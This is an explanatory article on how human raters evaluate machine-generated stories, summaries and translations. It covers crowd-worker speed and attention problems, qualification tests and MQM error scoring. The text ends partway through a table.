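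The significance tests also treated all 600 ratings in a run as independent, although a few workers had done much of the rating. If one person rated 60 of the 200 stories and gave each a 5 for likability, while everyone else averaged 3.4, the overall average would be 3.56. That increase of 0.16 is half the largest gap between human and GPT-2 stories on any day.

### Thirteen seconds a story

Amazon's records overstated how long workers spent on each story, because many workers accepted several HITs at once and then did them one after another. One worker averaged six minutes per story according to those records, but Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions and got a median of 13 seconds. To read a typical story in that time, the worker would have had to read over 600 words a minute, with no time left for the four questions. At 20 cents a story, that pace paid about $55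 an hour.

On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and in the worst run 72% did. Removing these workers' ratings from the day 2 data raised the coherence rating of the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Stricter entry filters helped little. When workers needed a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved HITs, 35% of the ratings still came from workers this fast.

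### Why showing both stories helped

Workers who saw both stories in one HIT rated GPT-2's clearly lower for coherence, relevance and likability. They rated the two about the same for grammar, as the teachers did, because GPT-2 usually wrote grammatical sentences.

Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories start to rate them more generously. The averages fit this fairly well. Human-written stories scored no higher when shown beside GPT-2's than when shown alone, while GPT-2's relevance score fell from 3.44 to 2.70. If workers had only been exaggerating the gap to show they had noticed it, the human scores would probably have risen too. But most workers rated only one or two stories, so they had little time to get used to bad ones. They may instead not have known what a 3 meant, since the scale's only labels were "lowest" and "highest".

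The human story gave raters a basis for comparison. If a story is supposed to be about dentists but drops them halfway through, raters can more easily mark it down for relevance when they also see one that stays on topic. Without a human story for comparison, a score of 3.8 in one study and 3.6 in another may reflect which stories each group of raters happened to see, so researchers can't use the two scores to rank the systems.

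Showing stories side by side didn't make individual workers agree much more. Karpinska and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each kind of story, so the low figures mean that workers couldn't agree on which GPT-2 stories were better than others. The average ratings could still distinguish GPT-2's stories from human ones because each average was based on 600 ratings. Ratings like these may be good enough to rank two systems but useless for identifying a system's worst stories.

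### How the teachers differed

The three teachers, recruited through the researchers' contacts, were all qualified to teach English to speakers of other languages. Each rated all 200 human stories and, a week later, all 200 GPT-2 stories, without being told that a machine had written the second set. Their ratings differed clearly between the two sets, even though they never saw human and GPT-2 stories side by side.

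Training may not be the only reason, because the teachers had read 200 human stories before they reached GPT-2's, which gave them a reference point that the workers lacked. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, and most workers stopped well before that. Nobody tested teachers who began with GPT-2's stories, or workers who read 200 human stories first. Three more teachers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, gave the same ranking, but they also rated the human stories first.

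Agreement statistics would not have shown that the teachers were better raters. On the human stories, alpha for coherence was 0.14 both for the teachers and for the workers on day 1. All three teachers gave the same coherence score to 25% of the stories, compared with 16.5% for the workers, but the teachers gave mostly high scores and so would have agreed more often by chance. The teachers agreed most on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (alpha 0.54), probably because many of those stories clearly departed from the prompt. On likability, they agreed no more than would be expected by chance.

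The coherence of GPT-2's stories was the hardest to judge. The teachers assumed the stories had an author and spent time trying to work out what the author meant by sentences that made no sense. Their average time per story rose from 70 seconds to 87.

Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of the ratings on which they had disagreed most. In about a fifth of cases, one of them had made a mistake and corrected it on a second reading. In others, only one teacher had recognised a reference, or they disagreed about whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and they still differed on the rest because of how strict each of them was. Workers on Mechanical Turk could not discuss their ratings, so their low agreement may partly reflect similar honest differences in judgement.

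The teachers cost surprisingly little. Three ratings each for 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 from the first group of teachers and $262.50 from the Upwork group. If a requester throws out 42% of the workers' ratings for speed, each remaining one costs 41 cents. The teachers' ratings cost 31 and 44 cents. (Researchers without friends who teach English should expect to pay the higher price.)

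### Guessing who wrote the text

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked workers whether a person or a machine had written a text, instead of how good it was. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five stories, news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by a machine. The machine texts came from GPT-2 for half the workers and from GPT-3, its much larger successor, for the other half. All the workers were in the United States, had approval rates above 95% and had completed more than 1,000 HITs.

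Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where random guessing would give 50%. Workers in the GPT-3 groups answered "human" about two-thirds of the time. They were nearly as confident as the GPT-2 groups, choosing "definitely" about half the time.

The researchers sorted the reasons in 150 of the comments about GPT-3. About 47% concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content, such as whether the text contradicted itself. The other 28% were beliefs about what machines can do. One worker judged a text human "Because it talked about love which robots know nothing about." Another thought a missing comma suggested a human writer because a computer would not have left it out, while a third took perfect punctuation as a sign of a human writer. GPT-3 wrote fluently, so its mistakes were more often in the content, which fewer workers considered.

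Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new workers. One group read advice to watch for repetition and false statements and to ignore grammar. Another practised on three texts and saw the right answer with an explanation after each. The last group did the same with three pairs, each containing a human text and a GPT-3 text.

| Training | All texts | Stories | News | Recipes |
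|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Written advice | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Three practice texts | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% |
| Three practice pairs | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% |

Only the practice texts significantly improved workers' accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After the practice, half of the reasons workers gave were about content, up from a quarter, but they were still wrong 45% of the time.

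The results with practice pairs don't contradict the benefit of side-by-side display in the story ratings. Workers given practice pairs saw them only during training and then judged single texts. They also judged text from a stronger model, and the better of two stories isn't necessarily the one that seems more human.

### What a failure to distinguish can mean

A tie can result from inattentive raters, unskilled raters, a badly framed question or good machine writing. Researchers have to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

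Researchers can check attention by including text that any reader would mark down. OpenAI did this in the GPT-3 news experiment, where participants identified 86% of the deliberately bad articles. The GPT-2 groups in Clark and colleagues' study served a similar purpose, but their 57.9% accuracy is weak evidence that people were reading closely. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which trained raters identified GPT-2's writing 71.4% of the time. The texts and setup differed, but GPT-2's writing probably contained signs that many of the workers missed.

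Karpinska and colleagues' best evidence is on framing, which they tested by keeping the texts and the type of worker the same and changing the display. Ratings were nearly tied when workers saw one story at a time, but similar workers distinguished between the same stories when they saw them together. The near-tie therefore can't have come from the stories being equally good.

Neither study isolated the effect of rater skill well. The teachers differed from the workers in training, but also in how many stories they read and in what order. Clark and colleagues compared 22 workers with 11 graduate students in language technology, but only in a small pilot. The students commented more on repetition and common sense, and the workers more on grammar. Without a full comparison, the 49.9% result could come from GPT-3's fluency, the workers' habits, or both.

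If skilled, attentive raters can't tell two texts apart in a well-framed task, the texts are equal for that purpose, though they may still differ in ways that readers don't notice. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that software could distinguish human stories from those of five language models by their narrative choices alone, with surface style removed. The human writers tended to make rarer choices, which doesn't necessarily make their stories better.

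### Experienced readers and newer models

Some people are very good at recognising AI writing. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers on Upwork to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was written by AI. Half came from American publications and half from models released in 2024. On the first 60, four people who didn't use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five experts who often used chatbots for writing or editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. Across all 300 articles, the experts' majority vote was wrong once.

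Frequent use of chatbots was not enough to make someone an expert. The researchers found one of the five experts in a pilot, then tested ten more freelancers, all of whom had edited AI-written text, on five difficult articles. Half failed, and one who passed did not do well enough on the rest of the first 60 articles. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, because the researchers chose the experts partly by their scores on the first 60. The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 240 and on none of the first 60.

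Voting helped because the experts relied on different clues. One looked for the names Emily and Sarah, which appeared in most articles by two of the models. Another took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and caught only 5 of 30 articles by the newer model o1-pro. When the researchers told o1-pro how to avoid detection, that expert caught none of its articles, but the other four kept the majority vote correct.

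These results may not carry over to fiction or to models from late 2026. In the pilot, the less experienced readers identified 62.5% of AI-written stories, but mainly because the human ones came from Reddit and had slang and words in capitals. The clues that text is AI-written also go out of date. *StoryScope* notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than earlier models did.

Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee that someone can recognize a chatbot's writing. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a study in which academic peer reviewers did no better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI had written research abstracts. Practice with feedback seems to help. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers judged pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned the right answer after each pair became more accurate and better at knowing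 when they were unsure. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Clark and colleagues' three examples may have been too few.

Raters also tire as they practice. In a study of news articles, *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), accuracy fell after about 30 items, and people increasingly called everything fake. If raters typically need 10 to 20 stories to settle in, as the teachers did, they may work well for only a fairly short stretch before they need a break.

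### When readers prefer the machine

Whether people can recognise AI writing is a separate question from whether they dislike it. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from creative-writing master's programmes, and three language models imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and 131 college-educated people recruited through Prolific then judged pairs of passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The writers never judged their own passages.

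When the models had only instructions and sample passages, a majority of experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, while a majority of general readers preferred it in 44%. The groups disagreed despite the usual fixes for problems with language, effort and framing. The general readers came from the United States or Britain, had 100% approval rates, saw the passages side by side and had to explain each choice.

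The general readers liked passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. The experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and what the characters were thinking. They also agreed with one another far more, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 for the general readers. Shared taste may explain part of this agreement, since the experts had trained in the same kind of programme as the people they were judging.

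The general readers weren't choosing at random either. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) appears to use the same expert ratings but has 516 general readers, who picked the AI passage for writing quality 50–62% of the time, depending on the model. Some of them may have asked a chatbot to help with their explanations, and its answers may have influenced their choices. But if the preference is their own, it is the right measure for a publisher of popular fiction, while the experts' verdict is the right one for a creative-writing course.

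After the researchers trained GPT-4o further on each author's complete works, the experts switched to preferring the AI passages, choosing them in 62% of pairs. The general readers chose them in 69%. A leading AI detector identified 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of those produced after this training.

Research on complete stories is still limited. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a study in which readers struggled to tell AI stories from human ones and often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them. The 1,682 readers judged only three human stories and three AI versions based on them, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报 (*国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). That is enough readers to establish which of the six stories people liked, but three pairs are a very small sample for generalising about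 fiction.

This makes it harder to check raters the way Karpinska and colleagues did. GPT-2 wrote so much worse than people that they could treat a low score for the human stories as a sign that raters were unreliable. With a model whose writing experts prefer, the same score might be an honest opinion. A requester could instead deliberately damage some texts, for example by shuffling the sentences or attaching a story to the wrong prompt. A rater who scores a mismatched story as highly relevant to its prompt hasn't read both.

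## Choosing summary raters by qualification tests

Crowd ratings of summaries looked unreliable as early as 2010, even though a summary should be easier to rate than a story because the rater can check it against the article. Some researchers responded by testing workers before giving them the real task.

### A warning from 2010

Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, had Mechanical Turk workers repeat an expert evaluation from a 2009 conference. Competing systems had written 100-word summaries of ten news articles on each of 44 topics, and experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10. Gillick and Liu picked eight systems and had two workers score each summary, for $55 in total. To save time, workers read two expert-written summaries instead of the ten articles.

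One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words. It read well because a journalist had written the sentences, but it ignored the other nine articles. Experts and workers both ranked it first for linguistic quality. For overall quality, the experts ranked it sixth, while the workers narrowly ranked it first.

The workers did better on the other seven systems, where their average scores gave the same ranking as the experts' except for one swapped pair in the middle. So the workers' main failure was giving too much credit to fluent text with the wrong content.

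Their individual scores were very noisy, though. Two workers scoring the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, compared with 3.3 for scores chosen at random. Experts weren't perfectly consistent either. The competing systems had produced 226 pairs of identical summaries, and an expert gave both copies the same overall score only 53% of the time, although the two scores never differed by more than two points.

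Gillick and Liu required a 96% approval rate and rejected nearly 30% of HITs because workers finished them in under 25 seconds. They also warned that they would reject scores that deviated from other workers' average, which gave workers a reason to guess what others would say. Someone who noticed that the baseline summary left out the main point might still have given it a high score to avoid rejection.

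Gillick and Liu suggested giving workers a narrower task, such as checking which facts from the expert summaries appear in the machine summary. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) later developed a version of this task for crowd workers. Gillick and Liu also advised anyone using non-expert raters to have them score some summaries that experts had already scored.

### From 200 workers to eight

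In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried to find better workers by giving 200 Mechanical Turk workers a series of tests, in four rounds of 50.

| Stage | What workers had to do | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| Entry filters | Have a US account, an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved HITs | 200 |
| Attention check | Follow an instruction to ignore the task and choose certain answers | 138 |
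| Qualification test | Judge summaries of three articles with at most one mistake | 26 |
| Endurance test | Score 40 summaries in ten HITs, which took about an hour | 12 |
| Final task | Compare 120 summaries with reference summaries within a week | 8 |

The attention check was part of the qualification test, which began with training. Workers read definitions of six qualities, saw examples, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then answered yes or no to whether each summary was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article, and focused on its most important information. The researchers graded these answers against their own ratings.

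In the endurance test, workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 only on how well it captured the important information. In the final task, workers saw a reference summary and four machine summaries, and gave each machine summary two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much of its information appeared in the reference and the other for how much of the reference's information it contained.

Finding the 12 workers who passed both tests cost $514, or about $43 each. That total seems to include full pay for all 26 workers invited to the endurance test, so the true cost was probably lower. Some of the savings came from low pay. The qualification test paid $1, which the researchers calculated as $2 an hour, and the 174 workers who failed it earned nothing more.

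### What the tests selected for

The qualification test selected people who applied the six definitions much as the researchers did. The endurance test had no answer key. Workers passed by completing all ten HITs, so it selected people with the time and patience to do an hour of rating for $7.50. Of the 26 workers invited, 19 completed at least one HIT and 12 completed all ten.

One of the 12 workers submitted most HITs in less time than the researchers thought it would take to read the article. Their estimate assumed 130 words a minute, and many adults read much faster, so the timing alone is weak evidence of careless rating. But this worker also agreed much less with the others. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 for all 12 workers and 0.45 without this one. Zhang and colleagues still invited the worker to the final task, because the pipeline had no rule for removing someone who finished but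 rated badly.

Three researchers not involved in the study also took the endurance test, and their alpha was only 0.20. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that their workers could match or surpass experts. But the workers' higher agreement doesn't show that their judgement was better. Which information in an article is most important is partly a matter of opinion, and the researchers may have disagreed because they had thought about it more.

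### Agreement before and after selection

Zhang and colleagues gave the final task to three groups: the pipeline's workers, 276 workers who had met only the entry filters, and eight workers from a pool that CloudResearch had vetted. They also applied a statistical filter called MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) to the 276 workers' ratings. MACE estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of agreement among workers, and the requester then drops everyone below a chosen threshold.

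| Raters | Workers | HITs with any ratings | Raters per HIT | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry filters only | 276 | 30 of 30 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Entry filters and MACE, threshold 0.5 | 53 | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| Entry filters and MACE, threshold 0.7 | 21 | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| CloudResearch pool | 8 | 30 of 30 | 8 | 0.51 |
| Pipeline | 8 | 30 of 30 | 8 | 0.53 |

The workers in the first row all had approval rates of at least 99%, but they barely agreed with one another. Keeping only those who had taken long enough to read the texts and had done at least three HITs left 25 workers and hardly changed alpha.

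MACE reached the highest alpha in the table, 0.75, at its stricter threshold, but it left 12 of the 30 HITs with no ratings. That alpha is also partly circular, because MACE keeps workers whose answers agree with each other and alpha then measures how much those answers agree.

Selection may explain only part of the pipeline's improvement. Its eight workers had training and an hour of practice before the final task, and each completed all 30 HITs, while the 276 others did about two each. All 200 applicants received the training, but those who failed the test never did the final task, so nobody knows how much the training and practice helped.

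Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the final task at $27 per rater for the pipeline, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE, which discards most of the ratings after the requester has paid for them. The $27 excludes the $514 spent on recruitment. Including it raises the cost to about $91 for each of the eight pipeline raters, still much less than MACE. Because the pipeline saves only $4 per rater compared with CloudResearch, a requester would have to run about 16 tasks of this size with the same eight people to recover the $514.

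### Consistent without being correct

To check the workers' accuracy, Zhang and colleagues picked 50 questions at random from the final task and compared each group's median answer with that of a group of experts. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.03 for the pipeline workers, 0.08 for the CloudResearch workers and 0.10 for the workers left after filtering with MACE.

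These figures are very imprecise. The true correlation for the pipeline could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.65, so the study can't show that the workers were bad at the task, but it also gives no evidence that they were good at it, even though the pipeline and CloudResearch workers' answers correlated significantly with each other. Three language models matched the experts' answers much better, with correlations from 0.73 for GPT-3.5 to 0.83 for GPT-4, which shows that the experts' answers were not arbitrary.

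Some of the workers' mistakes are hard to explain as differences of opinion. One reference summary was about a chief executive who rarely spoke in public, and the machine's summary was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." The question was how much of the machine's summary appeared in the reference. Both the pipeline and the CloudResearch workers gave a median of 5 out of 5, and the experts gave 1. In another case, the reference and the machine's summary both reported that flooding had closed a main road in Oxford for the second time in a month. The experts gave 5 for how much of the reference the machine had covered, while the pipeline workers gave 2.5 and CloudResearch's gave 2. (The experts' answers aren't beyond dispute, since their own alpha was 0.52.)

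One likely reason is that the qualification test didn't cover the skill the final task needed. Someone can be good at spotting grammatical errors and repetition and still misunderstand a question about how much two summaries overlap. Zhang and colleagues recommend designing the tests around the final task and adding a check on correctness. A requester could check correctness with gold questions from the task itself, or with deliberately damaged items like those translation researchers have used.

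Selecting raters by agreement alone can make the ratings less accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 workers judge a summary by how well it reads, and 40 by whether it has the right facts. If the summary is fluent but has the wrong facts, like Gillick and Liu's baseline, 60 workers approve and 40 object. Keeping only workers who agree with the majority removes the 40 who were right. The remaining workers all agree, but the share of correct verdicts falls from 40% to zero. MACE has this weakness because it uses only the workers' answers, and a test with a sound answer key avoids it.

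### Approval rates, Masters status and attention checks

Few requesters screened workers this carefully. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, found 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk. About two-thirds set no requirement for approval rate or Masters status, and almost a quarter required an approval rate of about 95%. Only one paper required Masters status, which Amazon gave to workers its own models rated highly.

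Shimoni and Axelrod tested these options between May and September 2024. Their main experiment included 305 US workers recruited without such requirements, 296 with approval rates of at least 95%, and 59 Masters. Everyone answered eight questions about their phone use, then answered reworded versions of the same questions, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each person's two sets of answers.

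The average correlation was about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for workers with no requirement. The 95% approval group did only slightly better than workers with no requirement, and the difference could easily be chance. A second experiment with 647 people and a questionnaire about boredom gave similar results.

The approval filter did so little because almost everyone passed it. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers can keep a good record. Shimoni and Axelrod suggest that a threshold of 99.6%, close to the Masters' average, might work better, but the results from the 276 summary raters with approval rates of at least 99% give some reason to doubt this.

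The attention checks varied greatly in difficulty. Nearly everyone correctly answered 17 − 12, a question that stood out from the others. Only about 40% of non-Masters also clearly agreed that a runner would be tired after a marathon in extreme heat and that a student would be upset after failing an important exam. Fewer than 20% of non-Masters passed all five checks, compared with at least 90% of Masters. The last check required workers to disagree strongly that someone diagnosed with cancer would feel glad.

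Removing workers who failed the easier checks hardly helped. In the group with no requirement, it raised the average correlation from 0.11 to 0.16. Even workers who passed all five checks averaged below 0.5.

Strictly screening ordinary workers can also cost more than recruiting from a better pool. Each participant received $2, and Amazon's fee brought the cost to $2.80, or $2.90 for a Master. If a fifth of ordinary workers pass every check, each usable worker costs $14, compared with about $3.20 if 90% of Masters pass.

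CloudResearch had earlier advised that Masters were not worth the surcharge for basic surveys, but that no longer seems to have been true by 2024. Masters did have drawbacks. They were about 45 years old on average, compared with 33 or 34 in the other groups, and they had often done many similar studies. Nobody outside Amazon knew how many Masters there were. The experiments tested whether people gave consistent answers about themselves, which is easier than judging whether a summary is faithful to an article.

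### A randomised trial of quality-control questions

To find out how a check affects a study's results, researchers have to assign checks at random, because comparing people who pass with people who fail doesn't show this. Agley, Xiao and colleagues did so in *Quality control questions on Amazon’s Mechanical Turk (MTurk)* (2021). In November 2020, 1,603 workers signed up for their survey about mood, anxiety and drinking. All had US accounts, approval rates above 95% and at least 100 completed tasks.

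One group faced no extra questions. A second had to choose the US emergency number and the American word for an eggplant. A third had to deny having done business in Latveria, a fictional country from Marvel comics, and pass two attention checks. The last group faced all of these questions.

| Extra questions | Share screened out | Average depression score (0–27) | Hispanic share of those who remained |
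|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.2 | 19.4% |
| Location | 16% | 8.5 | 20.1% |
| Honesty and attention | 41% | 7.2 | 11.1% |
| All | 43% | 7.1 | 14.1% |

Anxiety and alcohol scores also fell with screening. Agley and colleagues could not determine why. They suggest that bad respondents may have favoured high answers instead of adding random noise, or that careless people may really have been more depressed. But random clicking would also raise the average depression score, because random answers to those questions produce a score of about 13.5 on average. If 43% of the unscreened group answered at random and the rest averaged 7.1, the overall average would be 9.9, close to the 10.2 the researchers found.

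In the same way, random ratings raise a poor summariser's average score and lower a good one's.

### The cost of a usable participant

Requesters could also leave the screening to a recruitment company. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023) ran the same survey on several platforms without funding from any of them. They counted a participant as high-quality if that person failed at most one of five attention checks and met several other conditions, such as spending at least three minutes on the survey and not sharing a location with any other participant.

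| Source | Participants | High-quality | Cost per high-quality participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 500 | 26% | $4.36 |
| Mechanical Turk, filtered by CloudResearch | 505 | 62% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | 496 | 68% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics panel | 575 | 53% | $8.17 |

CloudResearch drew on the same marketplace, so its filters more than doubled the share of good participants. The definition of a good participant was rather harsh on Mechanical Turk, because only 53% of Mechanical Turk participants had unique map coordinates, and honest people can share coordinates by coincidence. But the gap also appeared in a memory test that was not part of the definition, in which participants watched one of three short videos and later picked out its description. Only 52% chose correctly on Mechanical Turk, against 82% through CloudResearch and 83% on Prolific.

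The advertised price did not reflect this difference. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* reports that in February 2024 a response cost $1.86 on Mechanical Turk and $2.07 on Prolific. If Mechanical Turk had produced just 10% fewer usable responses per hundred than Prolific, a usable response would have cost almost the same on both.

Companies have an interest in such comparisons. Peer, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research*, found Prolific's data superior, and three of the five authors worked at Prolific. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels* (2021) objected to that paper's suggestion that using other platforms might be a misuse of research budgets. According to Douglas and colleagues, the reply came from CloudResearch's team, who had noticed that the Prolific team had switched off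 many of CloudResearch's quality filters. The Prolific team then added a second study with the filters on. The independent results in the table are close for the two companies, which supports CloudResearch's complaint about the filters. They also support Prolific's claim to be better than unfiltered Mechanical Turk.

### Honest disagreement and a narrower pool

Strict tests can exclude people who read carefully but disagree with the answer key. In Zhang and colleagues' qualification test, 112 workers passed the attention check but made more than one mistake. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been defensible, because the key covered coherence and importance as well as grammar and repetition. Even the three outside researchers hardly agreed on importance.

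Tests can also change who remains in the rater pool. The Masters were older than other workers, and in Agley and colleagues' trial, the groups with attention checks had a lower share of Hispanic participants. This matters if different people want different things from a summary. When researchers compared two very different summarisers across groups defined by gender, age and race, the ranking of the systems depended on which group did the rating.

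Screening may have narrowed the trial's sample less than it appears. People who click at random also answer questions about themselves at random, so the unscreened group may have had fewer Hispanic participants than it reported. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a larger and more recent study of 13,053 people, found that two early attention checks improved the quality of responses without making the samples less representative. This finding is much less reassuring about a pipeline that keeps 4% of applicants.

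A requester can make the test less likely to exclude careful readers with unusual tastes by scoring only the questions with clear answers, such as whether the summary contradicts the article.

But a small pool is still a problem even if the test is fair. Suppose 60% of readers prefer short, blunt summaries and 40% prefer fuller ones. In a panel of eight randomly chosen readers, most will prefer the fuller style 17% of the time, and the panel will split evenly another 23% of the time. Having the same eight people rate more summaries doesn't change these odds. With 101 readers, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about 2%. But at $43 per qualified worker and a 6% pass rate, finding that many would cost about $4,300 and take roughly 1,700 applicants.

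## Translation systems ranked by crowd workers and by professional translators

Machine translation researchers found a way to screen crowd workers without an answer key, by comparing each worker's scores with one another. With this screening, workers on Mechanical Turk ranked translation systems consistently. But when professional translators rated the output of newer systems, their ranking was quite different from the crowd's.

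Much of this work took place around WMT, an annual competition, now called the Conference on Machine Translation, in which systems translate the same texts and people rate the results. In the early years, most of the raters were researchers who had entered the competition. They ranked several translations of a sentence from best to worst without seeing which system had produced each one, but still slightly favoured their own systems. *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) points out that they also agreed poorly. Between 2011 and 2014, Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 for two different raters, and from only 0.41 to 0.58 when the same person judged the same translations twice.

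### Damaged copies as a test of the rater

Graham and colleagues proposed direct assessment, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100. To judge whether its meaning is right, the rater compares it with a human translation. Raters therefore need to know only the target language, which makes many more workers eligible.

To catch workers who weren't reading, Graham and colleagues secretly mixed in damaged copies of some translations. A damaged copy might have a few words replaced with unrelated ones, so that "The minister resigned on Monday" becomes "The minister purple harvest Monday". Someone who reads both versions should give the damaged one a lower score.

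Suppose two workers each score eight translations and, at other points in the task, their damaged copies:

| Translation | Worker 1: original | Worker 1: damaged | Worker 2: original | Worker 2: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 41 | 72 | 75 |
| B | 64 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| C | 90 | 62 | 68 | 70 |
| D | 55 | 58 | 77 | 71 |
| E | 71 | 30 | 74 | 78 |
| F | 83 | 66 | 81 | 73 |
| G | 49 | 32 | 70 | 72 |
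| H | 88 | 79 | 76 | 69 |
| **Average** | **72.25** | **52.25** | **74.75** | **72.75** |

Both workers gave the damaged copies lower scores on average, so the requester needs a significance test to tell whether the difference could be luck. One suitable choice is the paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

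For Worker 1, this is 20 / (14.6 / √8), or about 3.9. A worker who ignored the damage would get a result at least that high only about 0.3% of the time. For Worker 2, it is 2 / (5.2 / √8), or about 1.1, which a worker who ignored the damage would match or exceed about 15% of the time. With the usual 5% threshold, the requester keeps Worker 1's ratings and drops Worker 2's.

Worker 1 passes despite preferring the damaged copy of D, because the test considers all the pairs together. Worker 1 also doesn't have to agree with an expert or other workers. A much harsher rater, who gave the originals an average of 35 and the copies 15, could pass just as easily.

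Someone clicking at random still has a 5% chance of passing. The more serious weakness is that garbled phrases are much easier to notice than fluent mistranslations. A rater who judges only how well a sentence reads would pass by giving "The minister purple harvest Monday" a low score, but would then give a high score to the mistranslation "The minister resigned on Sunday".

### Strict and lenient raters

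Raters who pass still use the scale differently. Standardising corrects for this by expressing each score relative to the rater's other scores:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Suppose a lenient rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and a strict one averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Standardizing the scores converts both the lenient rater's 85 and the strict rater's 70 to +1. Without this step, a system could score badly just because strict raters scored more of its translations.

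Standardising each rater's scores assumes that raters saw translations of similar quality. If one rater saw only excellent translations and another only poor ones, both sets of scores would average zero after standardising, and the real difference in quality would disappear. Requesters can avoid this by giving every rater translations from a mixture of systems.

To test the whole method, Graham and colleagues repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation of translation between Spanish and English, in both directions, using only Mechanical Turk workers. The workers' rankings were in line with the original ones, and a similar number of judgements revealed more significant differences between systems. Evaluating each system cost about $40 for one language direction and one quality, such as fluency.

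*HUME* (2016), which proposed a rival method, also describes averages of many direct assessments as reliable and says that they correlate very strongly with one another. But its researchers struggled to find enough crowd workers who knew the required languages. They collected about ten judgements for most of their German and Romanian translations, and too few for Czech and Polish.

WMT made direct assessment its official method in 2017 and often used crowd workers to rate translations into English. The evidence that crowd workers could do this well came from older systems, whose mistakes were easier to see. By 2017, neural systems were producing much more fluent text, and nobody had shown that crowd workers could rate it equally well.

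### Professionals marking errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators rate output from WMT's 2020 competition. The ratings covered 1,418 segments (mostly sentences) translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. The study compared ten sets of translations for each language pair. People produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

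The translators used a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Instead of choosing a number, they highlighted up to five errors in each segment and gave each one a type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The researchers then added up the points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
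| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Matter of personal preference | 0 |

Suppose a system mistranslates a company's profit as a loss, which is a major error worth 5 points. The translation also has an awkward phrase (1 point) and a missing comma that doesn't affect the meaning (0.1 points). Its score is 6.1, where 0 is perfect. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems.

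Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them marked each segment. For comparison, Freitag and colleagues also collected ordinary ratings from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and from a separate group of six professionals. These raters could all see the rest of the document. The table shows how each group ranked the Chinese-to-English translations.

| Translation | WMT crowd, 0–100 | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, error points |
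|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 3.43 |
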